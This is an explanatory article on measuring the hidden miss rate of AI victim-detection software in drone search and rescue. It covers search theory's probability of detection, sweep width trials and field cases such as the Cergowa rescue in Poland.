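# Validating AI victim detection in search and rescue when misses are invisible

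## Why a missed victim leaves no record

Automatic victim detection uses image-recognition software to find missing or injured people in pictures from drones and other aircraft. Search and rescue teams have adopted it because drones take more pictures than people can look through. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) reports that a survey of a wide area can produce between 1,000 and 50,000 images, which trained members of the search team usually inspect one by one. At ten seconds an image, 50,000 images would take one person about 139 hours.

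Detection software is much faster than human inspectors but, like them, it sometimes overlooks a victim, and usually nobody finds out. This makes its miss rate hard to measure, and a search planner needs that rate to decide whether an area still needs searching.

### One flight, from camera to ground team

A search near the village of Cergowa, in south-eastern Poland, shows the whole process. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* (Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, 2021) describes it. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the detection software, SARUAV. On the afternoon of 28 June 2021, a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, who had suffered a stroke the day before, left his house and did not come back. Patrols on foot and on quad bikes, a rescue dog and a drone with a thermal camera searched through the night without finding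 him.

The next day the police drew up new sectors. Search planners generally divide the ground into segments, each with its own search and estimates. The mountain rescue service then flew a drone with an ordinary colour camera over the area. One flight lasted 13 minutes, covered 10 hectares and took 121 photographs. The camera pointed straight down, and neighbouring photographs overlapped heavily, so a person hidden by a tree in one might be visible in the next.

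The software, running on a laptop in the field, cut each photograph into tiles of 640 by 640 pixels and ran a neural network on every tile. Tiling matters because a person takes up very little of an aerial photograph. The manufacturer recommends a ground sampling distance (the width of ground that one pixel covers) of no more than 2 cm. At 2 cm, an adult lying flat is about 85 pixels long in a picture about 4,000 pixels wide.

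These detectors draw a box around anything that resembles a person and give it a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1. The software reports only the boxes that score above an alert threshold. In a real search, somebody has to set that threshold before the flight, and a score means little outside the detector that produced it. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) chose the best threshold for each of three detectors on clear daytime pictures, and the values ranged from 0.30 to 0.99.

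The 121 photographs from Cergowa gave 32 hits, which appeared as pins on a map. A human analyst looked at a cut-out of each hit and discarded those that were not people. The review took 2 minutes and 15 seconds, but the analyst had put it aside for several hours and returned to it only after 18:00. At 18:21 a rescuer reported that one of the hits was the missing man and passed on the coordinates. A ground team set out at 18:25, reached the place at 18:30 and found him alive.

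### Four outcomes, two of which look the same

The software can be right or wrong about a person who is there, and right or wrong about ground where there is nobody. That gives four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | On the ground | What the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| Found | A person in the searched area | An alert, which proves to be a person |
| False alarm (false positive) | A rock, a branch, a shadow | An alert, which proves to be nothing |
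| Correctly empty | Nobody | No alert |
| Miss (false negative) | A person in the searched area | No alert |

The last two rows have the same entry in the right-hand column. False alarms do not distinguish them, because a flight can produce twenty alerts on bushes and still miss the person lying between them. Once the reviewer has dismissed the alerts, the team knows only that the flight found no one.

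In the Polish search, the software processed photographs from four flights in one day. Three of the flights yielded 49 hits between them, none of which was the missing man. He was not in those photographs, but the rescuers could know this only because the fourth flight had photographed him somewhere else. If the network had missed him in the three pictures in which he appeared, all four flights would have ended with only dismissed hits, and nothing would have shown which flight had photographed him. An analyst also watched thermal video from flights the night before for hours and did not see the man. Niedzielski and colleagues do not report the area those flights searched, so it is unclear from their account whether he was ever in view.

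A human reviewer guards well against false alarms but poorly against misses, because the reviewer looks where the software has flagged something. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran a detector trained on daytime rescue scenes over 300 night-time drone photographs in which annotators had already marked 759 people, and it found two of them. The night scenes were urban and the training scenes were not, so darkness may explain only part of the poor result. Without the annotators' marks, an operator relying on the detector would have had no sign that the other 757 people were there.

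### Wrong place or weak detector

Search theory, a branch of applied mathematics that grew out of the US Navy's work against German submarines in the Second World War, starts from the premise that searching an area does not guarantee detection even when the object is there (Cooper, Frost and Robe, 2003, *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*). It uses three quantities to describe the resulting uncertainty.

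Probability of area (POA) is the estimated chance that the missing person is in a given part of the search area. Planners work it out from such things as the place where somebody last saw the person and the way people of that kind tend to behave when lost. Probability of detection (POD) is the chance that a search of an area finds the person if the person is there. The "if" is essential: a POD of 0.9 carries no information about whether anybody is in the area at all. Probability of success (POS) is the chance that a given search finds the person, and it is the product of the other two:

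POS = POA × POD

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a standard explanation of the subject that calls POA "probability of containment," also warns that nobody can ever know the actual POS of a search. Planners have only estimates, which they must revise when new clues come in.

A search with a poorly chosen area and an excellent detector might have a POA of 0.3 and a POD of 0.9. A search with a well-chosen area and a weak detector might have a POA of 0.9 and a POD of 0.3. Both have a POS of 0.27, so both fail 73 times in 100. An empty result is equally likely in both cases, so it gives no reason to believe one description over the other.

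But the two cases call for opposite responses. After a failed search, a segment keeps only the share of its probability that the search would have missed. In the first case that leaves 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 in the segment and 0.70 outside it, so the team should search elsewhere. In the second it leaves 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 in the segment and 0.10 outside, so the team should search the same ground again, preferably with a better detection method.

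A planner who assumes a POD without knowing it can easily misjudge why a search failed and choose the wrong response. The Coast Guard document advises that when the estimated chance of success over all searches so far is high and nobody has found the person, the searchers may be looking in the wrong place. This advice is sound if the PODs behind the estimate are accurate. If they are too high, the searchers may have been looking in the right place with a detector that missed the person.

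### Why a log of finds gives no miss rate

Developers of detection software usually report recall, the share of people marked in a set of test images that the software finds:

recall = found ÷ (found + missed)

For one widely used set of test images, aerial photographs of wilderness known as HERIDAL, the sum is easy. The test portion that Vinaykumar and Kamasani used contains 101 images with 337 marked people, and one of their detectors had a recall of 0.769, which comes to about 259 people found and 78 missed. Somebody marked all 337 in advance, so the missed ones can be counted. (Recall is also a narrower thing than POD. It concerns people whom an annotator could see in a picture, while a search can fail because the person never appeared in any picture.)

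An operational log records how many people the software found but not how many it missed. Suppose a rescue service has recorded 40 finds with its software. If the software missed 2 other people, its recall is about 0.95. If it missed 60, its recall is 0.40. The log is identical in both cases, and recording more finds would not help, because the number of people missed would still be unknown. Registries of drone rescues have the same limitation, since they count the people saved.

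The people a search finds are also a skewed sample of those in the search area. In June 2026, Fire and Rescue NSW (2026), the fire service of the Australian state of New South Wales, reported that a drone had located two overdue hikers in the Snowy Mountains after dark. Software detected them in the bush and a thermal camera confirmed the find, but the hikers had also been signalling to the drone with a red light on a mobile phone. People who are awake, mobile and signalling are more likely to appear in a report like this than somebody lying unconscious in brown clothes. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes test flights in which a motionless person in earth tones was among a detector's sixteen strongest candidates at most 7.5% of the time. Even a complete and honest collection of successful finds would give a planner little information about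 the chances of finding such a person.

Teams check mostly where the software has raised an alert, so their checks are unlikely to reveal a victim it missed. In the 2023 search in Japan for the hiker Patricia Wu-Murad, reviewers went through the 1,377 of 18,759 images that one detector had flagged, as Manzini and Murphy (2023) report in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*. The misses they describe were of search team members who happened to be in the pictures. Checking everywhere else would take a lot of work. Niedzielski and colleagues estimate that the ground their drone covered would have kept ten groups of three rescuers busy for two hours or more. Sending those thirty people to confirm that nobody was in the areas without alerts would use up the effort that the software is meant to save.

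Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than patients who test negative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving the unexamined patients out of the calculation makes a test's sensitivity (the medical name for recall) look higher than it is. Statisticians can correct for the bias if some of the patients who test negative also get the definitive examination. But simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* showed that the standard corrections become unreliable when a study contains few known false negatives, and search teams commonly have none.

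Unlike misses, false alarms all reach a reviewer. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's thresholds at one location to allow a chosen number of false alarms per image, and at new locations it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. A rescue team would notice an excess of that size within the first hour and would probably raise the threshold, which would reduce the false alarms. Raising the threshold cannot find anyone new and may lose people the software would otherwise have reported, but nothing the team routinely sees would show that loss. A team that tunes its software by experience alone will therefore tend to make it miss more people.

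### What a hidden miss costs

An overlooked picture can also misdirect later searches, because planners treat an empty search as evidence. The Coast Guard document calls an empty search a "negative clue", which lowers the probability that the person is in the searched segment and suggests that further effort might do better elsewhere. In its example, a segment with a POA of 0.60 is searched with a POD of 0.75, which leaves a POA of 0.15. The other 0.40 was outside the segment from the start, so the next search should probably go there.

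Suppose the detector's real POD in that terrain and light was 0.30. The segment's remaining probability is then 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, more than that of everywhere else combined. The planner, working from the wrong POD, marks the segment as searched and sends the drones and ground teams away from the most likely place. Every later search then starts from a map that contains this error.

Niedzielski and colleagues cite a Virginia study in which 46% of people with Alzheimer's disease who had been missing for more than 24 hours were found dead. The man at Cergowa had been gone for about that long when the software detected him. If it had missed him, the map would have shown his segment as covered, and the searchers would have had good reason to look somewhere else.

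Better record-keeping would not show how many victims the AI missed, because that number never enters the records. This leaves the question of how to measure misses that operations do not reveal.

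## Sweep width, the measure of how easily a person is detected

In a trial, unlike in a real search, the organisers know where every target lies, so they can count the misses. Search theory uses these counts to estimate the sweep width, a length that measures how easily a person is detected. It then combines the sweep width with the distance searched and the size of the area to estimate the probability of detection (POD). *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (Koester, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) argues that searchers should report what they saw and the conditions, and that planners should calculate the POD from those reports and the results of trials.

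The method goes back to B. O. Koopman, a mathematician in the U.S. Navy's Operations Evaluation Group during the Second World War. Members of the group had to spend years in the field with naval crews and produce results that people without scientific training could use. Koopman's account of search appeared in 1946 and stayed classified until 1956 (Koester, 2018, *Determining Probabilistic Spatial Patterns of Lost Persons and their Detection Characteristics*).

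### The lateral range curve

When a searcher moves in a straight line past a person lying still, the lateral range is the sideways distance between them at their closest point. A lateral range curve, p(x), gives the chance of detecting the person on one such pass at lateral range x.

Lateral range, the distance between searcher and person at the closest point of a pass, exists for both finds and misses, so each pass gives a yes or no at one known distance. Koester and colleagues explain that the distance at the moment of detection doesn't work because a miss has no such moment. The searcher failed to notice the person at every distance down to the closest one.

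For example, a hypothetical detector might have a 0.9 probability of detecting a person within 10 m of its track on either side, 0.7 from 10 to 20 m, 0.4 from 20 to 30 m, and zero beyond that. The detector passes once down the middle of a strip 60 m wide and 5 km long, with 300 dummies spread evenly over it.

| Distance from the track | Dummies | Chance of detection | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
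| 0 to 10 m | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 to 20 m | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 30 |
| 20 to 30 m | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |

On average the detector finds 200 of the 300.

### From the curve to one width

Sweep width, W, is the area under the lateral range curve:

W = ∫ p(x) dx

The integral runs over both sides of the track. For the worked example it is a sum of three rectangles, each 20 m wide because each band lies on both sides:

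W = 0.9 × 20 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 40 m

In the table, there are 300 dummies per 60 m of strip width, so a strip 40 m wide contains 200, the number the detector found. A detector that found every dummy within 20 m of the track and none farther away would also have found 200. W is therefore 40 m, the width of the strip that such a detector would have to cover to find the same number.

The number of people missed within half the sweep width of the track equals the number found beyond it. In this example, the detector missed 10 + 30 = 40 dummies within 20 m of the track and found 40 beyond 20 m. R. Q. Robe and J. R. Frost used this equality in 2002 in the first sweep width experiment on land, near Logan, West Virginia. Data from the woods give a ragged lateral range curve, whose area is awkward to measure. Instead, an analyst can add up the misses from the track outwards and the finds from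 the far edge inwards. The distance at which the two totals are equal is half of W.

The name "sweep width" misleads people. In the example, W is neither the width of ground on which the detector sometimes finds people (60 m) nor the distance between neighbouring tracks. It also cannot be calculated from the maximum detection range, though it can never exceed twice that range. Until the late 1970s, the Coast Guard based its figures for life rafts and similar objects mainly on maximum detection ranges, and Koester and colleagues report that the resulting sweep widths and PODs were too high.

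In September 1978 the U.S. Coast Guard began measuring lateral range curves directly. Its crews searched from cutters, small boats, helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft for boats and life rafts anchored at known positions, while a microwave ranging system tracked the searchers. Analysts could then work out the lateral range of every target a crew passed, including the ones nobody saw, and integrate the curve to get the sweep width, W. These experiments continued for more than twenty years and supplied the sweep width tables in the national and international rescue manuals.

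### Coverage

A sweep width describes a detector, an object and a set of conditions. To describe a search, a planner also needs to know how far the detector travelled and over how much ground. Coverage combines the three:

C = W × L ÷ A

Here L is the length of track inside the segment and A is the segment's area. When several searchers work together, L is the sum of their track lengths.

Suppose the 40 m detector searches a segment of 0.3 km², 500 m by 600 m, along ten parallel lines of 500 m. The track is 5 km long, so

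C = 40 m × 5,000 m ÷ 300,000 m² = 0.67

Every point in the segment, not just two thirds of the ground, had some chance of being seen, because with lines 60 m apart every point is within 30 m of a track.

Track length belongs in the formula because spacing alone can mislead. Koester describes a British rule of thumb from 1989, critical separation, which spaced searchers at twice the maximum distance at which they could see the object and assumed a POD of 50%. In field tests at this spacing, searchers could wander within their lanes to look into anything interesting, and they found 80% of the objects. Koester attributes the difference to the extra distance they walked, which raised the coverage without changing the spacing.

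### From coverage to probability of detection

The probability of detection (POD) at a given coverage depends on how well the searcher avoids going over the same ground twice. Search theory has three standard models of this relationship.

With **perfectly even tracks**, POD equals coverage as long as the strips the detector can see do not overlap. In the worked example, the strips are 60 m wide and the lines are 60 m apart, so the strips just touch and the POD is 67%, or 200 of the 300 dummies.

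**Random search** assumes that the path wanders over the segment without any plan. The U.S. Coast Guard document derives its formula by cutting the path into many short pieces. Cut the 5 km into 50 pieces of 100 m. Each piece effectively sweeps 40 × 100 = 4,000 m², or 1.33% of the segment, so it misses the person with a chance of 98.67%. If the pieces lie independently of one another, all fifty miss with a chance of 0.9867 multiplied by itself fifty times, which is about 0.51. With ever more and shorter pieces, the chance of a miss settles at e^−C, where e is about 2.718, and so

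POD = 1 − e^−C

At a coverage of 0.67 this gives 49%, 18 points lower than with even tracks, because the searcher crosses some ground twice and some not at all.

**The inverse cube law** lies in between. Koopman imagined an observer in a patrol aircraft looking for the wake of a warship. The chance of noticing the wake in a single glimpse is proportional to how large it appears to the eye, and at long range this falls with the cube of the distance. Adding up the glimpses along a straight flight gives a bell-shaped lateral range curve:

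p(x) = 1 − e^(−W² ÷ 4πx²)

With evenly spaced tracks, this curve gives POD = erf(√π/2 × C), where erf is the error function, which any spreadsheet can calculate. At a coverage, C, of 0.67, POD is 60%.

An inverse cube detector with a sweep width of 40 m would find 72% of people at 10 m, 27% at 20 m and the occasional person at 50 m. It has the same W as the invented detector, so the two would find the same number of dummies on one pass through a wide field of them. They would perform differently on closely spaced parallel lines, because their detection curves have different shapes and W measures only the area under the curve.

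The gaps between the three answers change as the searcher adds track:

| Track in the 0.3 km² segment | Coverage | Random search | Inverse cube | Even tracks, 40 m detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.67 | 49% | 60% | 67% |
| 7.5 km | 1.00 | 63% | 79% | 86% |
| 10 km | 1.33 | 74% | 91% | 93% |

In the last column, the POD rises more slowly than coverage once neighbouring strips overlap. The figures there assume that repeated passes over a spot are independent, which they often are not. Only a detector that never missed anyone within its range would reach a POD of 100% at a coverage of 1. In every column, doubling the track from 5 to 10 km falls well short of doubling the POD.

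Modest differences in POD correspond to large differences in search effort. According to the Coast Guard document, reaching a POD of 79% takes a coverage of 0.79 for a perfect detector on even tracks, 1.0 under the inverse cube law and 1.56 for random search. In the worked segment, those coverages require 5.9, 7.5 and 11.7 km of track.

### Which curve to use

Koopman thought that "All actual situations can be regarded as intermediate curves" between perfect tracks and random search, and the inverse cube law falls near the middle. Rescue manuals adopted it for that reason and have printed it for decades, though its physical basis is thin. According to the 1996 Coast Guard document, nobody had ever confirmed it as a model of visual detection in any situation. It often predicts POD surprisingly well for fairly large objects, in good conditions, on parallel tracks. It tends to overestimate POD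 in poor conditions or for small objects, such as a person seen from the air.

Navigation error is one of several things that push a real search towards the random curve. If the searcher strays from the intended line by varying amounts, the lateral range curve measured from that line has the same area but a lower peak and longer tails. The flatter the curve, the less the searcher gains from careful spacing. The Coast Guard document recommends the random formula once the typical sideways error (one standard deviation) is as large as W. For the 40 m detector, that is an error of 40 m, much larger than usual for a drone that steers by satellite positioning.

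Koester and colleagues recommend the random formula for people on foot, who go round obstacles, leave the line to check possible sightings and look behind boulders. They also find it suitable for straight, evenly spaced tracks when the terrain and vegetation are uneven, because the gaps in the leaves are as irregular as a wandering path. A drone over open moorland may therefore do better than the random formula predicts, but over broken woodland its estimate should not be raised because its flight lines are straight. Wrongly choosing the random formula also does less harm, since an estimate that is too low leads to a second flight over ground already searched, while one that is too high sends the teams away from the person.

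### What changes with a camera and software

The definition of W is not specific to sight, and experimenters have applied it to other senses. In New Zealand, Koester and others measured how far a whistle blast and a shouted reply carry, and found a daytime sweep width of 332 m for hearing the reply. A camera with detection software also has a lateral range curve, although several of the curve's features are specific to the machine.

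Its edges are sharp. An observer's chance of seeing somebody fades with distance, but a camera pointing straight down has no chance at all of photographing anyone outside the frame. Suppose the worked detector is a drone whose pictures cover only 20 m on either side of the track. The outer band disappears from the sum:

W = 0.9 × 20 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 m

On the same ten lines, coverage drops to 0.53. The random formula gives a POD of 41%, and even perfect flying gives only 53%, because the pictures leave out a 20 m strip between each pair of lines.

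Inside the frame, the detection chance of a camera pointing straight down probably varies less with lateral range than that of an observer looking sideways. The Coast Guard document has a model for such a sensor, in which the chance is a constant M across the strip and zero outside it. On even tracks POD equals coverage until coverage reaches M, and after that

POD = 1 − (1 − M)^(C ÷ M)

At a coverage of 1, this gives a detection probability of 75% if M is 0.5 and 68% if M is 0.25, compared with 63% for random search. Precise flying therefore helps a strong detector much more than a weak one.

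W also depends on the alert threshold. If the team raises the threshold to get rid of false alarms, and the three detection chances fall to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, W falls from 40 m to 28 m. The POD of the same flight, calculated with the random formula, falls from 49% to 37%. The flight plan, the photographs and the map of the area covered would look the same as before.

Lowering the threshold increases W, even when it makes the software less useful. Software that raised an alert on every tile of every picture would have a detection chance of 1 across the frame and the largest possible W, but it would be useless. The Coast Guard document separates detection, which is noticing that something is there, from recognition, which is realising that it is the object of the search. The older theory seldom ran into this problem because a human observer does both at once when an object is close by and in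 plain view. Software with a low threshold leaves most of the recognition to a reviewer. Its sweep width means little unless its developers also report the threshold, the number of false alarms, and whether they counted all the software's finds or only those a reviewer confirmed.

Flying higher widens the strip of ground the camera covers but puts fewer pixels on each person. The worked example has an average detection chance of 0.67 over a strip of 60 m. At twice the height, the same camera would cover 120 m with a ground sampling distance twice as coarse, and W would grow only if the average chance stayed above 0.33. *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (Marques, Escribano Macias and Angeloudis, 2023) offers a method for finding the best height for any airborne thermal detection system. The height that gives the largest W may not be the best one for a particular search,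 because a lower and flatter detection curve gains less from evenly spaced tracks.

The effect of posture on detection depends on the viewing angle. A walking searcher will usually spot a standing person more easily than one lying down. From directly above, a person lying down is usually easier to spot, because a standing adult shows little more than a head and shoulders, less than a third of the length of the same adult lying flat. The background also affects detection. When the U.S. Coast Guard tested helicopters and airboats over ice, it obtained new lateral range curves and larger sweep widths than over water.

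Each version of the software therefore has its own sweep width for each kind of target and terrain. Retraining a network changes its chance of detection at every distance, by amounts that can't be predicted from the old curve. A change in conditions can have as large an effect, as with the daytime detector that missed almost everyone in night pictures.

For helicopters over the sea, the international rescue manual tabulates W by height, visibility and type of object. No such tables exist for drones, according to Sulaiman and Pierce (2023), in *Modelling Maritime SAR Effective Sweep Widths for Helicopters in VDM*, although the maker of ViDAR, an automatic detection camera for aircraft, claims sweep widths for it. Helicopter tables took years of expensive trials, and most British search teams are small charities, so Sulaiman and Pierce tried simulation. They began with helicopters so that they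 could check their results against the published tables. Their program flew a simulated observer past randomly placed rafts, boats and ships, 4,000 times for each object, and decided each detection from the resolving power of the eye, the visibility and the distance to the horizon. The results were far from the published tables, with a gap of 47.5 km for a large ship seen from 600 m up in very clear air. They concluded that their model left out too much.

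In an earlier simulation that came closer to the drone problem, D. Perkins flew a virtual camera drone up a grid with one target and some randomly placed obstacles in each row, varying the drone's height, the lens and the density of the obstacles. Sulaiman and Pierce report Perkins's conclusion that a simple field method can approximate a drone's W. But the simulation left open how the clumping and height of obstacles affect W, and trees often grow in clumps. Until somebody checks such models against flights over real targets, a simulated W is a reasonable guess for planning a trial, but it shouldn't be relied on to declare a segment searched.

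### How far the theory has been checked on land

Sea rescue has used search theory since the first U.S. national manual of 1959. In 2003, Cooper and colleagues found that apparently no one had tried to apply it comprehensively on land, though people had borrowed parts of it. They called for sweep width experiments.

Koester and colleagues ran five sweep width experiments, two in Virginia and one each in New Mexico, Washington State and California. Volunteers walked a marked route and reported every dummy they saw. The adult dummies were stuffed coveralls, white and orange for high visibility, blue for medium and green for low. Each experiment produced between 128 and 434 detection opportunities, and the estimate of sweep width (W) stabilized after about 100.

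The sweep widths ranged from 142 m, for a high-visibility adult in a Virginia forest in winter, to 17 m, for a low-visibility adult in dense forest in Washington. In the worked segment, walking five kilometres over 0.3 km² gives a POD of 91% on the random formula if W is 142 m, but 25% if W is 17 m, so the same effort is a thorough search only in the first case. The searchers averaged 8.7 years in search and rescue and 47 previous searches, and those with more searches did not detect more dummies.

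These experiments showed that teams can measure W on land, though few have done so since. Koester writes that the hoped-for land tables, comparable to those for the sea, never appeared, because an experiment takes a lot of people and organisation and the method is hard for non-researchers to follow. That led to a search for a quicker way to estimate W. Chiacchia, Frost and colleagues (2014), in *Use of the Visual Range of Detection to Estimate Effective Sweep Width*, pooled ten detection experiments from across North America. For each, they compared W with the range of detection, Rd, roughly the distance at which a searcher on the spot can make out the object. A planner can measure Rd in minutes, without a laser rangefinder.

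Across all ten, W was about 1.645 times Rd, with an R² of 0.827. (R² is the share of the variation in W that the rule accounts for, from 0 to 1.) The fit was much weaker for objects that were harder to see:

| Visibility of the object | W ÷ Rd, as measured | R² | Recommended factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.773 | 0.867 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 1.556 | 0.560 | 1.6 |
| Low | 1.135 | 0.319 | 1.1 |

A planner who could see a drab dummy at 36 m would multiply that distance by 1.1 to get a sweep width of about 40 m, the value used in the worked example.

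The overall R² of 0.827 overstates how well the rule works in the cases that matter most. For low-visibility objects, such as an unconscious person in brown clothes, the rule accounts for less than a third of the variation in W. Chiacchia and colleagues say that the medium- and low-visibility classes and dry country need more experiments. The R² also measures how well the rule fits the experiments that produced it, which is easier than predicting a new one. The factors come from searchers at ground level, so the ten experiments don't support using 1.1 or 1.8 for a neural network analyzing images taken from directly overhead. A drone team could do the equivalent work for its own system.

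A good shortcut to W is of little use unless W predicts POD. Kenneth Chiacchia and Heather Houlahan, of the Mountaineer Area Rescue Group in West Virginia, published a study testing this in the *Journal of Search and Rescue* in January 2023. According to an article in The Dominion Post, a West Virginia newspaper, they measured PODs in the field and derived sweep widths from them, and Chiacchia concluded that the theoretical relationship between the two holds for searches on the ground. Sulaiman and Pierce also cite the pair as having shown that W is a good predictor of POD.

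This is the most direct support the theory has on land, but it is narrow. The data took six years to collect, and Chiacchia told the newspaper that the findings were mainly valid for the Appalachian north-east and might not carry over to the deserts of the south-west. The findings also concern searchers on the ground, so they make the approach credible for drones with detection software but provide no numbers for them.

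### Whether land is too varied for one width

The obvious objection is that land varies much more than the sea from one mile to the next. A single segment may contain meadow, bramble, boulders and spruce, and a searcher's view can change within a few steps. If this objection holds, a single W for such ground averages conditions that have nothing in common.

Defenders of the theory reply that the lateral range method already accounts for this variation. Each pass in an experiment is recorded as a detection or a miss, whether the cause was a branch in the way, a gust of wind or a glance in the wrong direction. The resulting curve therefore includes these accidents at the rate at which they happen in that kind of terrain. If they outweighed everything else, the curve would show no relation between distance and detection. Koester replies that Robe and Frost's experiment in West Virginia showed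 the distance between searcher and object to be the most important factor, even in a highly variable land environment. The theory also does not require a single W for all land. The eightfold range from 17 m to 142 m is a reason to measure W locally and to distrust values measured elsewhere.

The reply works for ground that is varied in the same way throughout. It works less well where a segment consists of large, distinct patches. Suppose that half of the 0.3 km² in the worked example is fairly open, with a W of 60 m, and half is scrub, with a W of 20 m. The average is still 40 m, and the random formula still gives 49% for 5 km of track. Calculated separately for each half, the POD is 63% in the open and 28% in the scrub, or 46% overall. The 49% figure is only three points too high for the whole segment, but it is 21 points too high for the scrub.

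Now suppose that closed forest canopy covers half the segment. A colour camera sees no ground there, so W is zero, while W in the open half is 80 m. The average is again 40 m, but the true POD is 74% in the open and zero under the trees, or 37% overall. If the person was equally likely to be in either half, a search that finds nothing should leave the planner about 79% sure that the person is under the trees, provided the person is in the segment.

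More flying makes the error worse. With 20 km of track, the averaged calculation gives a POD of 93%, and a planner would very likely cross the segment off. The true POD is 50%, and more flights can't raise it because that camera can't detect anyone under the canopy. Planners can avoid this error by drawing segment boundaries along the edges of the vegetation and giving each kind of ground its own W, so that the forest stays marked as unsearched.

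## The stages at which a detection system loses a person

A drone team can lose a person at four stages. The person may lie outside every photograph. A closed forest canopy may hide the person from the camera, in which case a better detector would not help. The software may raise no alert on a person in plain view, or a reviewer may dismiss a correct alert. A sweep width from a field trial combines all these losses into one number. Separating them shows where a team loses most people and which losses a test of the software alone can measure.

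### Four chances multiplied

For one flight over a segment, and a person who is in that segment:

POD = in frame × visible × flagged × accepted

"In frame" is the chance that at least one photograph covers the person's position. "Visible" is the chance that somebody who knew where to look could make out the person in one of those photographs. "Flagged" is the chance that the software raises an alert on the person, and "accepted" is the chance that the reviewer recognises the alert as a person. Each chance applies only to people who passed the earlier stages, so somebody in frame but hidden under a dense tree counts as a miss under "visible" and is not counted under "flagged".

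Suppose the four chances are 0.95, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. Out of 1,000 people in such segments:

| Stage | Chance | Lost here | Still in the running |
|---|---|---|---|
| In frame | 0.95 | 50 | 950 |
| Visible | 0.70 | 285 | 665 |
| Flagged | 0.90 | 66 | 599 |
| Accepted | 0.90 | 60 | 539 |

The POD is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.54. A developer could truthfully advertise 90% recall for this software, and the team would still miss 46 people in 100.

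If the developer removed all of the software's misses, the POD would rise only to 60%. With the existing software, a second flight direction that raised "visible" from 0.7 to 0.8 would bring the POD to 62%.

The multiplication is exact only if all four numbers describe the same people on the same ground, but planners have to take them from different places. Suppose half the people are in the open, where all of them are visible and the software flags 95%. The other half are in a wood, where 40% are visible, most of them only partly, and the software flags half of those. Overall, 70% are visible, as in the table, but the software flags only 82% of the visible people because some show only a leg or a shoulder. A planner who uses the 95% from a test on open ground calculates a POD of 57%, when the true figure is 49%.

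### In the frame

The Norwegian police search with a thermal camera from a height of 100 m. According to Nilsen, in *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations*, the image covers a strip at least 60 m wide. The standard pattern spaces the flight lines 50 m apart, which leaves 10 m of overlap to allow for errors.

Hills quickly use up that margin, because the strip's width is proportional to the drone's height above the ground. If the drone holds its altitude while the slope rises 30 m beneath it, the strip shrinks to 42 m, and 8 m out of every 50 m (16% of the ground) appear in no picture. Murphy and Manzini recommend "stair stepping", which means dividing the slope into patches of roughly level ground and flying each at its own altitude. They add that the method fails on cliffs and steep drops.

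This is the only one of the four chances that a team can work out afterwards without knowing where the person was. If the camera stores a position with each picture, a map of the pictures shows the gaps. Some drones don't store positions for video, which makes even this check impossible.

A manhunt in western Germany shows the value and limits of such a map. In April 2025 a man suspected of murdering a family in the village of Weitefeld disappeared, probably into the surrounding forest. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes the search. A research aircraft took 30,454 photographs of 25 km² at about 4 cm per pixel. Over five days, 160 volunteers went through the 10,659 pictures of the most promising 10 km² and marked 405 objects. Police checked on the ground the 238 that seemed relevant, but none was the suspect.

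In August his body turned up in an open field, about 200 m from where the flight plan had ended. The map of the flight would have marked that field as unsearched. But searchers would probably not have found him with longer flight lines, because he had died inside an underground concrete water pipe about 100 m from the field, and heavy rain later washed his body out.

### Visible in the picture

No camera shows a person inside a pipe or under the slab of a collapsed building, but what trees, boulders and walls hide depends on the camera's angle. A camera pointing straight down shows somebody sitting behind a boulder, while somebody under a tree may be visible only from the side. Nilsen's solution is to point the camera 75 degrees below the horizontal. As the drone flies forward, each point on the ground crosses the picture from top to bottom, and the camera sees it at every angle from about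 60 degrees to vertical.

All those views come from one compass direction, so a person on the far side of a trunk may be hidden in all of them. The Norwegian pilots therefore cross medium or dense vegetation in two opposite directions, and in four when they need a high POD. Nilsen acknowledges that nobody has measured how much POD each extra direction adds in different terrain.

With a thermal camera, the person also has to differ in temperature from the background. Exposed skin can be anywhere from 0 to 38 °C, according to Nilsen, and a sleeping bag or thick clothing hides much of the body's heat. On a cool night after a sunny day, rocks and trees give off stored heat and fill the image with bright shapes. At dawn and dusk, a person and the ground can reach the same apparent temperature, which is called thermal crossover. In *WiSARD* (Broyles, Hayner and Leung, 2022), the thermal detector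 found two people at dusk whom the colour detector missed, and the colour detector found someone on a rocky shore whom the thermal detector missed. Carrying both cameras raises the chance that at least one shows the person, to the extent that they fail at different times.

### Flagged by the software

A person in plain view can still be too small for the detector to find. At the Norwegian settings, one thermal pixel covers about 9 cm, so an adult lying down is 18 to 22 pixels long and 5 or 6 pixels wide at the shoulders. In the HERIDAL photographs, which many detectors are trained on, the average box around a person is 64 pixels square. Murphy and Manzini advise crews to choose an altitude at which people appear the same size as in the detector's training images.

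Flying lower than the altitude at which the detector's training pictures were taken can be just as harmful. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person walking along a trail and ran a standard detector on full-resolution tiles of each frame. With the same settings, the walker was among the detector's sixteen strongest candidates in 91.7% of frames from 117.5 m but only 3.8% from 9.3 m. A version trained on everyday photographs showed the opposite pattern, with 88.5% at 9.3 m and no more than 18% above 60 m.

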